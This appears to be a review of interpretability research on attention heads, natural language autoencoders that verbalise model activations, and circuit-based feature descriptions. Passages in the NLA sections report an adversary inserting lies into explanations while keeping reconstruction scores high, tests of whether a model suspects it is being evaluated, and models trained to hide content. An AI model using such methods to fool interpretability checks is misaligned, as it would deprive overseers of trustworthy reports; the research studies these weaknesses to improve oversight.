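The tokens that the third head attends from and to most strongly are mainly names of places, with some of people and teams. In one passage, the head attends to "Kidd" from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although Jason Kidd is best known as a Net. So the head may not link related names, such as a team and its player, as one might guess from its top tokens.

The researchers then tested the head on sentences they wrote themselves. From "Madrid", the head attended to "Messi" rather than "Modrić", although it was Modrić who played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to "Zambia", the only non-European country in a list. For a larger test, they generated 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities were in the same country when one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. A head whose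 attention didn't depend on geography would do this about 20% of the time.

The head's weights help explain the result. Luger and colleagues computed the head's query for each country and its key for each city in short neutral sentences, then subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key. On average, a country's query had a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of cities elsewhere. Countries and their own cities are slightly similar in the residual stream (+0.17), so the head's weights reverse the sign of the similarity.

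From these numbers, the head appears to avoid the cities that belong, so the researchers call its behaviour same-set suppression. This can single out the foreign city. For example, if the four local cities have scores of −2, the foreign city has a score of 0, and the head can read nothing else, softmax gives the foreign city a weight of 0.65 and each local city 0.09. The foreign city gets the most weight because the other scores are lower, even though nothing has raised its own.

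Luger and colleagues don't claim that this describes everything the head does. The head is also active in some passages that aren't about places, and in others it attends between places in the same region with no odd one out. The 98% is a success rate on one kind of sentence, which the researchers wrote after forming the hypothesis. It shows that the mechanism exists, but not how much of the head's activity in ordinary text comes from it.

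### From "Ivory" to "a"

At first, no description made sense of the attention pattern in one passage. The head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a", in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The weight is real, but the meaning of "a" doesn't explain it.

The passage is about a trip to Zambia, and Ivory Coast is the only other country it mentions. In the QK attribution, the strongest feature pair was an Ivory Coast feature at the query and a Zambian feature at "a". To test whether the country mattered, the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with other places and measured the attention to "a" again.

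| Place at the query | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |

The attention nearly disappears when the place at the query belongs with Zambia, which fits same-set suppression. This doesn't explain why a word like "a" would have a Zambian feature. The only earlier token related to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, so Luger and colleagues searched for heads that attend from "a" to "chikumbuso". They found one in an earlier layer whose OV circuit writes the same Zambian features that the later head responds to. The earlier head therefore copies the information from "chikumbuso" to "a", and the later head's attention depends on that information at "a".

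Someone who saw only the later head's pattern would name the wrong source. Jain and Wallace suspected this problem in recurrent networks, but here the responsible component is known. A routing claim such as "the model looked back to the name of the Zambian charity" would look false from this pattern, because the head attends to "a". The claim would be partly right as a description of the whole route.

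With most other African countries at the query, the attention falls from 0.87 to around 0.27, which is still well above Zambia's 0.08. Being a different country from Zambia can therefore account for only part of the attention from "Ivory", and the rest remains unexplained.

The other gap is that the researchers changed the country at the query but didn't remove the Zambian features from "a". They could subtract what the earlier head wrote there from the input to the later head's key, leaving everything else unchanged. If their account is right, attention from "Ivory" to "a" should fall, because the Zambian feature was raising that score. With "Zambia" at the query, the same change should increase attention to "a", because it removes the reason for the suppression. Both results together would be much stronger evidence than either alone, since a change that merely damaged the key would be unlikely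 to have opposite effects.

### Interventions since 2019

Jain and Wallace changed attention weights by hand, and Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that this separated the weights from the part of the model that computes them. Interventions on features mostly avoid this objection because researchers change the input to a head's QK circuit, and the model's own parameters compute the new attention pattern.

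In the banana experiment, Kamath and colleagues flipped the model's answer by shifting the query from "yellow" toward "red". After the shift, the heads that respond to a match attended less to "banana", and the heads that respond to a clash attended more. In further tests, they flipped the answer by scaling the output of just one head of either kind. These experiments connect a feature to an attention pattern and the pattern to an output, which the 2019 experiments couldn't do.

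Gurnee and colleagues tested some of the line-breaking heads by changing only the text. They first looked at these heads in a wider range of texts and noticed that heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one sometimes attend to "@@" instead. "@@" is a delimiter in files that list changes to source code, and a model might have reason to start counting characters there. So they expected a stray "@@" in ordinary prose to disrupt the count.

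When the researchers inserted "@@", the heads attended to it as well as to the previous newline, and the model became much less likely to predict a line break, whose probability had been 0.79. The researchers then inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same positions. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly code or delimiters. Strings that drew more attention away from the newline tended to lower the line break's probability more.

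This makes good use of the fact that heads have several jobs. The failure was predicted from the heads' behaviour in source code, and a description based only on line-wrapped prose would not have predicted it. Because the prediction could have been wrong, its success is more informative than another passage that fits the description.

An attention pattern that looks ordinary can still mislead a reader who doesn't test it with an intervention. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions that tell a model not to use a certain word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the average attention weight on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, and the average weight on "Do not" was 0.006 either way. These averages don't support an explanation such as "the model overlooked the words 'Do not'", or one that blames too much attention to the forbidden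 word. They cover all heads, though, so a few important heads could still differ.

### Reading the attended token in words

A text explanation could help at a token like the "a" in the Zambia passage, where the word gives no clue to what information a head might read there. An NLA explanation of that activation might mention Zambia, a claim about content that the attention pattern can't provide. QK attribution would still be needed to show that the head responds to this content, because an activation contains a great deal that any one head doesn't use.

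Outside researchers could try this on an open model. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced that Neuronpedia, a site for interpretability data, now has HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. The downloadable data cover Gemma-3-27B, for which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released an NLA. A researcher could look for a head that attends strongly to a word with little meaning of its own and then read the NLA's explanation at that word.

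The comparison would need a control, because an NLA explanation may mention the general subject of a passage at almost any token. In a text about a trip to Zambia, "Zambia" might appear in the explanation of "a" regardless of what the earlier head wrote. The researcher could remove that head's output at "a", run the rest of the model, and generate the explanation again. If "Zambia" appeared much less often over several samples, the explanation would reflect information that the head had brought in.

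The head should also be in a layer close to the one the NLA explains. Otherwise, an explanation from a later layer could correctly mention Zambia at "a" even if the information reached that token too late for the head to use.

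## Explanations that rebuild the activation but may be false

If an NLA explanation of the "a" in the Zambia passage mentioned Zambia, anyone could check it by reading the passage. But people mostly want explanations of things they can't check this way, such as what the model is about to do or how it arrived at an answer. A high reconstruction score doesn't prove that such an explanation is right, even though it means the AR rebuilt most of the activation from that text. Several studies from 2026 measured how misleading the score can be.

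### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call an invented statement in an explanation a confabulation. To study confabulations, they ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then extracted every claim that could be checked against the text and judged whether it was true. Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about particular names, sources or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, the explanation got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Even the false claims were usually related to the text.

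They also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true. This repetition is useful evidence, but it is weaker than agreement among ten independent explanations, because neighbouring activations share much of their content and the same AV explains them all. If the AV tends to draw a wrong inference from some subject, it can repeat that inference at every token.

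Another experiment tested the reconstruction score more directly. The researchers deleted one claim *c* from an explanation *z* and measured how much worse the AR did without it:

$$\text{cost}(c) = \lVert h - \text{AR}(z_{\setminus c})\rVert^2 - \lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

On average, deleting a true claim worsened reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so the AR relied more on the true claims. But the difference was noisy within individual texts, and the researchers consider the AR only a weak check on any single claim. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training while reconstruction improved. If the reward had penalized false claims effectively, that share should have fallen.

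All these results concern claims about the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not test claims about the model's own processing in this way.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, attribute the problem to the reconstruction criterion itself. To rebuild an activation, the AR needs a text that distinguishes that activation from others, but the text doesn't have to state correctly what the activation does in the model.

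They imagine an explanation that links an activation to apologetic words such as "unfortunately" and adds that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The link to apologetic words may be all the AR needs to reconstruct the activation. In that case, deleting the claim about a decision would not change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only by as much as the new words happened to alter the reconstruction.

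They contrast this with an experiment in which Lindsey's team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The attribution graph had a "Texas" feature on the path to "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model's internal "Texas" state could be described as "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State", and an AR that recovered only Texas from either phrase would score them equally. Only the first phrase describes how the model got to Texas, and testing whether the model uses Texas to find the answer requires an intervention.

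This argument shows that a false clause can go unpenalized, but not how often that happens. Šekrst and Geld admit that their Texas example is idealized, because a real activation contains much more than one concept. The clause about softening bad news might well help the AR, since the activation before a gentle sentence probably differs from the activation before a blunt one. But "the model is about to use gentle wording" might help just as much without claiming that the model decided anything.

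The deletion experiment fits this account quite well. Deleting false claims related to the text hurt the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims, so claims that were false but close to the text still helped the AR somewhat. For example, the name of the wrong Korean chronicle still points to the right subject. On this reading, true claims help most mainly because they are closest to the text.

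Šekrst and Geld make the same distinction about the experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied how much a situation looked like a test. A state that represented only that a prompt sounds artificial or is formatted like a benchmark would have produced the same results, so the experiments don't establish that the model *suspects* anything.

The warm start can also change what an NLA writes without lowering its score much. NLAs warm-started on implausible statements reconstructed activations nearly as well, even though 99.3% of the statements they wrote were implausible.

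### A line-up of true and altered explanations

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the AR can pick a true explanation out of a line-up. The experiment used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and one activation from near the end of each of 40 conversations. Each line-up contained the AV's own explanation, which counted as the true account, and up to eight alternatives. The AR turned every candidate text *c* into a reconstruction, and its score was the cosine between that reconstruction and the real activation:

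$$s(c) = \cos\big(\text{AR}(c),\, h\big)$$

The result is the share of alternatives that scored lower than the true account, so guessing would give 50%. The set-up favours the NLA because the AR was trained alongside the AV, and the AR's score uses the real activation, which a human reader never sees.

The true account won all 320 comparisons against explanations of activations from other conversations. Denamganaï then had a language model alter one, two or four claims in the true account and leave the rest almost untouched. In one case, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". A second model checked that the meaning had changed. The true account won only 56 to 64% of the comparisons against these altered versions. With a single altered claim, it won 60%, and the 95% interval (47 to 73%) includes chance.

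The geometry largely explains this. The reconstruction misses the real activation by an angle of about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. Someone who stands 22 metres from a target and steps 1.6 metres sideways is then

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06$$

metres away, which is hardly any farther. Denamganaï measured an increase of just this size, 0.06 degrees on average, for accounts with one false claim. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much. So the score prefers a false account in the original words to a true account in different words.

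The AR may still respond slightly to truth. Denamganaï also swapped single words mechanically, in six ways, without trying to make any claim false. The true account beat these versions 48 to 51% of the time, slightly less often than it beat the fluent false accounts. Denamganaï had predicted the opposite, that the fluent false accounts would be harder to reject.

A weakness of the design is that it treats the AV's explanation as true. AVs confabulate, so some of the claims that Denamganaï altered were probably already false. For those claims, there is no reason to expect the AR to reconstruct the activation better from the original explanation than from the altered one, which would pull the result toward 50%. The experiment also covers only one NLA for a small model, and NLAs for larger models may do better.

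### Paying the verbalizer for accuracy

Ordinary NLA training never compares a true account with a false one, so one could add a reward for being right. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this for Qwen3-8B. They first trained their NLAs for 500 steps on reconstruction, then for 50 more with an extra reward. In this last phase, Claude Opus 4.8 compared each explanation with the text before the activation and with four sampled continuations of that text. It gave the explanation an accuracy score *s* from 1 to 9, and the reward became

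$$r_{\text{new}} = r + \beta\,\frac{s-5}{4},$$

where *r* is the usual reward for reconstruction. With β = 0.0213, the accuracy term accounted for about half of the variation in the reward.

Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The only clear drawback was that the NLAs became less likely to mention a concept the researchers had injected into the model.

Keeping the extra phase short mattered. When Bazzani and Mossing penalized false claims throughout training, the explanations made fewer false claims mainly because they became vague. One test document is an announcement from a Korean language programme, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA's explanation mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The explanation from the NLA trained for accuracy throughout described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is correct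 but much less specific.

Even in the short phase, Opus 4.8 is instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims about "the model's inner state", because neither the text nor its continuations can confirm them. An AV trained this way should become more reliable about the document, but there is no particular reason for it to become more reliable about the model. This could mislead readers, who may trust its claims about the model more after checking several of its claims about the document.

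### Training the model to keep its content readable

Some false details may be hard to avoid because the activation doesn't contain the true ones. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) audited a released NLA for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. The NLA scored 0.84 overall, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the audit found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims.

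This is a lower bound, because the method isn't very sensitive. In a control where the activation did contain a topic, the method recovered it only 28% of the time. But simple probes also recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as accurately as the general subject. Dingeto concludes that most of the details are missing from the activation. In that case a better AV wouldn't help, because it would still have to guess them.

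Dingeto found a different failure in small synthetic models, where every activation's true content was known. In all five standard training runs, the AV and AR developed private codes, false wordings that the AR had learned to depend on. An AR trained separately mostly ignored these wordings. NLAs for real language models have shown little sign of this so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing barely lowered the score. In Denamganaï's experiment, a typical rewrite by an outside model did about 2% as much damage as swapping in an explanation from another conversation.

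Dingeto proposes to train the model under study instead of the AV. The method, called RECAP, attaches small linear predictors to one of the model's layers and trains everything together:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}\big(h(\theta),\, y\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The second is the predictors' error in reading chosen content *y*, such as whether a certain word is present, from the activation *h*. The number *w* sets the weight of the second term. To make that term small, the model has to keep the chosen content in a form that a linear probe can read.

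Dingeto tested this on Pythia-160M, a small open model, with 64 chosen words. New probes, trained separately from the predictors, distinguished present words from absent ones with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for a model trained without RECAP. (AUC is the chance that a true case scores higher than a false one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The model became only slightly worse at predicting text. A newly trained AV benefited less. It stated the chosen content correctly 44 to 46% of the time, compared with almost never without RECAP.

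So the probe may be more useful than the improved explanations. In a further test, an adversary inserted lies into explanations while keeping their reconstruction scores high, avoiding about 87% of the penalty the lies would otherwise have carried. A probe on the RECAP model still separated the lies from true claims with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than guessing.

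RECAP requires someone to choose the content before training, which is possible for words in a document but not for a motive nobody has thought of. It also changes the model, so it can't help explain an existing model unless someone trains that model further.

### How the model reached its answer

Claims about computation are harder to test than claims about the text. Bazzani and Mossing tried to test them with 4,913 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. They told Qwen3-8B to give only the final number, so any intermediate steps had to happen inside the model. They then sampled five NLA explanations of the activation just before the answer, and Opus 4.8 judged whether any of them mentioned a plausible method, such as Vieta's formulas.

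Scores on this test rose early in training and then declined, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information about the method may not help the AR enough, so the AV replaces it with something that improves reconstruction more. If so, training an NLA for longer can make it worse for this purpose.

A high score would still leave some doubt, because the model may have used a different method from the plausible one in the explanation. If the AV can recover the problem and the answer from the activation, it can also supply a textbook method that connects them. One control is to give another language model only the problem and the answer, ask it for an explanation in the same style, and check whether the judge rates its methods as equally plausible. Open NLAs produce hints of a method on problems like these, but rarely a coherent series of steps.

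Bazzani and Mossing's hint-influence test has a clearer right answer. The test gives Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marks the correct option, and then one in which the square marks a wrong option. If the model picks the marked option but answers correctly without the square, the hint caused the error. If it gives the same wrong answer either way, the hint made no difference. Bazzani and Mossing collected 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty, and asked Opus 4.8 to use the NLA explanation of the last square to tell the two kinds apart.

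Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had run a similar-looking test, in which the explanations had to reveal whether the squares marked right or wrong options, which is a fact about the text. The newer test concerns what the model would have done without the hint, and the NLAs made little progress on it. Their scores stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and giving the AV activations from more layers and positions made no difference. One possible reason is that a single activation contains little information about what the model would do with a different prompt.

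Bazzani and Mossing cite a larger study with similar findings. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviour from open models and found its causes by editing the prompts. For example, they gave Gemma-3-27B a short function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, the model gave the output range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is actually 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

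The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It saw only the transcript in one condition, and could also use an NLA, an activation oracle or SAE features in the others. On 1,294 predictions about Gemma, none of the tools helped. The NLA changed the AUC by −0.012, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. Results were similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

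The tools' outputs almost always described both the concept the edit targeted and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the NLA text included a statement of the form "X causes Y" only 0.6% of the time. In the randomNum case, an explanation might mention the parameter names and the wrong range without saying that one led to the other. This is roughly what we would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument, since the AR can identify an activation from the two topics alone.

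The result is limited evidence about NLAs. Opus 4.8 could already make reasonable guesses from the transcript, and nobody knows how much better a perfect tool could do. The same kinds of tools have clearly helped in tests where researchers had trained a model to hide something, and the hidden content stands out in those tests because it isn't in the prompt. In Karvonen and colleagues' cases, the cause is already in the prompt, and the difficulty is telling which part mattered.

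They also asked how much the NLA had contributed to the case studies in the original NLA paper. They described the rigged-calculator behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. In all ten samples, both models' first guess was that the model with the calculator had computed the answer itself and favoured it over the tool's. A language model can therefore write this account without access to the activations, so the account's plausibility is weak evidence that the AV got it from them. The account may still be true, and the attribution graph supports it.

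### What a circuit trace would catch

Karvonen and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why the connections were missing, one of which is that activations are incomplete evidence about causes and finding the connection requires access to the model's weights or circuits. This remains a conjecture because all three tools in their study read activations.

The randomNum case would be a good test of it. If the parameter names caused the mistake, an attribution graph should have a path from features for "max" and "min" to the wrong upper limit. Heads at or before the position where Gemma writes that limit should also attend to the names, or to tokens that already carry information from them. Karvonen and colleagues barred their predictor from changing anything inside the model, because that would come close to running the experiment it was meant to predict. A graph of the original prompt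 alone wouldn't break this rule, so researchers could add it as a fourth tool and see whether the predictions improve.

A circuit trace is a more independent check on an explanation than the reconstruction score, because training an NLA does not push the trace to agree with the text. The AV and AR train together, so the AR can learn to reconstruct the activation from whatever the AV tends to write, true or false. Attention patterns come directly from the model under study, and researchers train feature dictionaries without the explanations.

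The two aren't completely independent, however. A language model often writes the feature labels, and it may be biased toward the same plausible stories as the AV. Šekrst and Geld also point out that the graph in the Dallas experiment describes a substitute for the real model. They regard such a graph as a hypothesis until an intervention on the original model confirms it.

Some false claims would also get past a circuit trace. The table below lists invented false claims about the Dallas question.

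| False claim | Would circuit evidence catch it? |
|---|---|
| The model is thinking of California. | Yes, as long as the dictionary has a feature for Texas. |
| The model got the state from the word "capital". | Probably. The graph should trace Texas back to "Dallas", and attention patterns can help confirm the route. |
| The model represents Texas but doesn't use it. | Only with an intervention, such as replacing Texas with California. |
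| The model has Houston in mind as well as Dallas. | Perhaps not. A feature for cities in Texas would be active either way. |
| The model answers "Austin" because it wants to impress the user. | No. The path from Dallas to Austin would be the same with or without this motive. |

The problem in the Houston row may be the most common in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between NLA explanations and SAE features, but note that the explanations are often more specific than the features. A broad feature can therefore support a true detail and a false one equally well.

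Researchers could use Denamganaï's altered explanations to find out how serious this is. They could give a judge the labels of the active features instead of the AR's score and ask it to choose between "trademark" and "copyright". If the only relevant label were "legal compliance", the judge would have to guess. Tracing the circuit wouldn't help with this pair either, because a connection between two features is no more specific than their labels.

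## Descriptions written from attention features and circuits

A label based on the passages where a feature is most active can easily miss conditions under which the feature is inactive. For example, one feature in GPT-2 Small is active at the end of web addresses, such as the "com" of "http://video.cnbc.com", but not at the "com" of "http://twitter.com". Twitter addresses are unlikely to appear among the feature's strongest examples, so someone reading those examples would have no reason to suspect an exception.

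In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) found the exception in the weights of the attention head that computes the feature. They reversed the usual order by starting with the circuit and deriving the description from it.

### What counts as one attention feature

Whole heads are poor units for this kind of description. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected features from all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. They trained SAEs on the joint output of all heads in a layer, so one feature is a direction that several heads can write together. They judged about 80% of the GPT-2 features they sampled to be interpretable.

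Such a feature's activation splits into contributions from each head *h* and each earlier position *j*. Before the threshold, and with bias terms left out, it is

$$\sum_{h}\sum_{j} a^{h}_{ij}\,\left(x_j W_V^{h}\right) w_h^{T},$$

where $w_h$ is the part of the SAE's encoder that reads from head *h*. With the attention weights $a^{h}_{ij}$ held fixed, the split identifies the position that supplied the content, but not why the head attended there.

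Kissane and colleagues also tested one of their labels and found exceptions to it. In a small two-layer model, they had labelled a feature as predicting "board" by induction, when a token that came before "board" appears again. A short program that detected this pattern agreed well with the feature's stronger activations. But in a million tokens, they found 68 places where the pattern was present and the feature did not activate. Often another token was more likely to come next, so the label needed a condition about competing patterns.

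*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Lorsa, a method that replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads trained to reproduce the layer's output. Each small head can write along only one direction. In Pythia-160M, an open model, about 6,000 of them replace the 12 heads of a layer, and 64 are active at a time. One Lorsa head performs induction only for the word "you", which the original model splits almost equally between two heads. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads combine work from several ordinary heads in this way.

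Researchers can check the descriptions of some of these units exhaustively. When Llama-3.1-8B processes "36+62=", three Lorsa heads carry the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three descriptions.

Lorsa still leaves part of the attention pattern unexplained. Groups of its heads share a QK circuit, because giving each head its own small one made the reconstruction much worse. He et al. also report that most Lorsa heads are inactive, and that the method can't find units that span several layers. Jermyn et al. have explored a related replacement for attention layers, the multi-token transcoder.

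### Rules instead of labels

Elhelo and Geva (2024) used attention heads' parameters to infer what the heads do, without running the model. Friedman and colleagues later did this for individual features and tested the results on text. They trained a separate SAE on the output of each head in GPT-2 Small, so each feature is a direction in one head's output and excludes anything that several heads write jointly.

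Each rule involves an input feature *k* at an earlier token and an input feature *q* at the current one. Two scores, which depend only on weights, describe how they affect an output feature with encoder direction *u*:

$$V(k) = f_k W_V u^{T}, \qquad A(q,k) = f_q W_{QK} f_k^{T}$$

The value score *V* measures how strongly *k* promotes the output feature if the head attends to it. The attention score *A* is the same coefficient that QK attribution uses, and measures how strongly *q* makes the head attend to *k*. The rules take three forms:

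- A skip-gram rule applies when both scores are high. In the paper's illustration, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- An absence rule applies when the head attends strongly to something that lowers the output feature. "Montreal" followed by "speaks" would be an exception to the rule about Canadian cities.
- A counting rule applies when the result depends on how often a pattern occurs, or on which of two patterns occurs more often.

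The input SAE has 24,576 features, so there are about 604 million possible pairs. To shorten the list, the researchers keep the 100 earlier-token features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 current-token features with the highest attention scores. They then rank the remaining 10,000 pairs in one of two ways. The simpler way is to multiply the two scores. The other is to estimate, from a small amount of text, how much the output feature would change if a pair's contribution to attention changed slightly.

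The final description is a list of rules joined by "or". For one feature in the first layer, a single rule explains most of the behaviour: "If" appears earlier in the text and "then" is the current token. The researchers can translate the first layer's input features into tokens like these, but rules in later layers refer to features that need labels of their own.

### A word that switches a feature off

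For the web-address feature, the best skip-gram rule is "://" followed by "com". "twitter" suppresses the feature mainly by drawing attention away from "://", because its attention score is 0.097 and that of "://" is 0.079. It hardly lowers the feature directly, since its value score is −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://".

The effect can be large. Suppose that the feature activations multiply both attention scores by 100, and that the head can read nothing else. (The factor of 100 is invented.) With scores of 7.9 and 9.7, softmax gives "://" a weight of 0.14 and "twitter" a weight of 0.86. The input to the web-address feature falls from 0.119 to

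$$0.14 \times 0.119 - 0.86 \times 0.007 \approx 0.011.$$

Someone who saw only the attention pattern might conclude that the head uses "twitter" to recognise the address, but attending to "twitter" stops the feature from activating.

Friedman and colleagues looked for such distractors by taking each feature's strongest rule and searching for another input feature with a higher attention score and a negative value score. In the first layer, they found one for at least a quarter of the features, and distractors became more common in higher layers. A distractor found in the weights may not often matter in practice, since between 5 and 25% of the passages that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor.

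The researchers then tested the effect on text. For features in the first layer, they took passages that matched a rule and inserted one to four copies of the distracting word at the start. On average, the output feature became less active as they added copies. This is good evidence that absence rules describe something the model does, because the researchers predicted the change from the weights before they altered the text.

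Counting is less obvious, because softmax takes an average and an average doesn't normally grow with the number of items. A head can get around this by placing some of its attention on the start-of-text token. Suppose that this token and each copy of a word have equal attention scores, and that only the word promotes the output feature. With *n* copies, the share of attention on the word is

$$\frac{n}{n+1},$$

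which gives 0.5 for one copy, 0.67 for two and 0.75 for three. In GPT-2 Small's first layer, Friedman and colleagues found a feature that tends to be more active when "games" occurs several times, but they report only a few examples of counting.

### How well the rules predict

To test the skip-gram rules, Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from each head and used the rules to predict whether a feature was active. Half of each feature's test passages were among those that activated it most strongly, and the other half were random passages in which it was inactive. They conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. The ranking based on text found more of the active cases with a short list of rules, but also produced more false positives. Predictions were generally worse in higher layers, even with longer lists.

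The result is encouraging, but the test is fairly easy. Random passages rarely resemble the ones that activate a feature, so an overly broad rule will seldom produce a false alarm, as the researchers acknowledge. For instance, a random passage is unlikely to contain "://" followed by "com", so the test would hardly penalize a rule that left out the exception for "twitter". Passages that match the rule but don't activate the feature would test it better.

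A list of 100 rules is also hard to read, even if each rule is clear. And the rules treat each pair of features separately, although a head adds up the effects of all pairs. For example, "then" might stop attending to "if" when the two are far apart, because features that represent their positions affect the total.

### Turning circuits into sentences

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) also start from weights and circuits but mostly write their descriptions in ordinary language. They describe transcoder features, which represent what the feedforward blocks compute. They treat attention heads as the routes through which earlier tokens activate those features.

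The first method, WeightLens, needs no example passages. It finds tokens and earlier-layer features that have unusually strong connections to the target feature. It then runs each candidate token through the model alone and keeps those that activate the target feature. The result is a list of words, which a language model can rewrite as a sentence. WeightLens produced validated lists for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B.

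The single-token check removes a lot of noise, but also some real connections. One Gemma feature responds to plotting code and has a strong connection from an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted". Neither word activates the plotting-code feature without context, so WeightLens drops both and keeps "receptor", which does activate it.

CircuitLens is for features that depend on context. It works in five steps:

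1. Sample 100 passages that activate the feature, including weak activations as well as strong ones.
2. Calculate how much each earlier token contributed through each attention head, and hide the tokens that contributed little.
3. Optionally, let the model continue the text and record which new tokens the feature helped to produce.
4. Group the passages according to the features and heads that contributed.
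5. Ask a language model to describe each group in one short sentence, then to combine these sentences into one.

In the fourth step, the researchers compare passages by Jaccard similarity. If *S* is the set of features and heads that contributed to the activation in one passage, and *T* is the set for another, then

$$J(S,T) = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S \cup T|}.$$

If two passages have four contributors each and share three of them, their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. A clustering algorithm then groups similar passages without a preset number of groups, and can leave some passages out. Two passages about different subjects can end up in the same group if the same circuit activated the feature in both.

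For one feature in layer 12, the activating words had no clear pattern, but the tokens that contributed through attention included "the", "this", "former" and "latter". This suggests that the feature responds to things the text has already mentioned or marks as definite.

Grouping by circuit can also split a feature too finely. It split a feature for colour words into one group for white clothes and another for green or black containers, leaving a grey mouse and a blue frock in neither. Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that a single group would have given a clearer description.

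### Comparison with labels from examples

Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored the descriptions with four measures, all of which rely on a language model. Clarity is high if new text that this language model writes from the description activates the feature strongly. Responsiveness is high if the feature is more active on existing passages that fit the description than on others. Purity is high if the passages that activate the feature fit the description. Faithfulness is high if changing the feature changes the explained model's output in the way the description implies.

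The table averages the published scores for ten layers of Gemma-2-2B.

| Source of the description | Tokens searched | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | 2.3 billion | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Examples alone | 2.3 billion | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Circuits and weights | 24 million | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Circuits | 24 million | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.03 |

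On the same data, the circuit-based descriptions were clearer than the labels from examples in all ten layers. Their purity was higher in four layers, equal in three and lower in three. With about a hundredth of the data, they matched the labels on clarity but did worse on responsiveness and purity. Adding the word lists from WeightLens reduced the difference.

It isn't clear which part of CircuitLens produced the gain. CircuitLens uses 100 passages per feature in its main setting, while the example-based method uses 15. The reported variants also don't separate the effect of hiding irrelevant tokens from the effect of grouping passages. Giving the example-based method more passages might help a little, although Golimblevskaia and colleagues cite earlier work in which using more than five to ten made little difference.

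Faithfulness was close to zero for every method, so these descriptions are evidence of what activates a feature but little evidence of its effect on the output. The researchers suspect that other parts of the model compensate when one transcoder feature changes, and they suggest changing groups of features or whole circuits instead. CircuitLens also freezes the attention patterns, so its descriptions don't explain those patterns.

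### Describing why a head attends

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, describe the signals that make a head attend to a particular token. They first split the head's QK matrix into channels, each of which pairs one direction at the query with one at the key:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{c} \sigma_c\, u_c v_c^{T}$$

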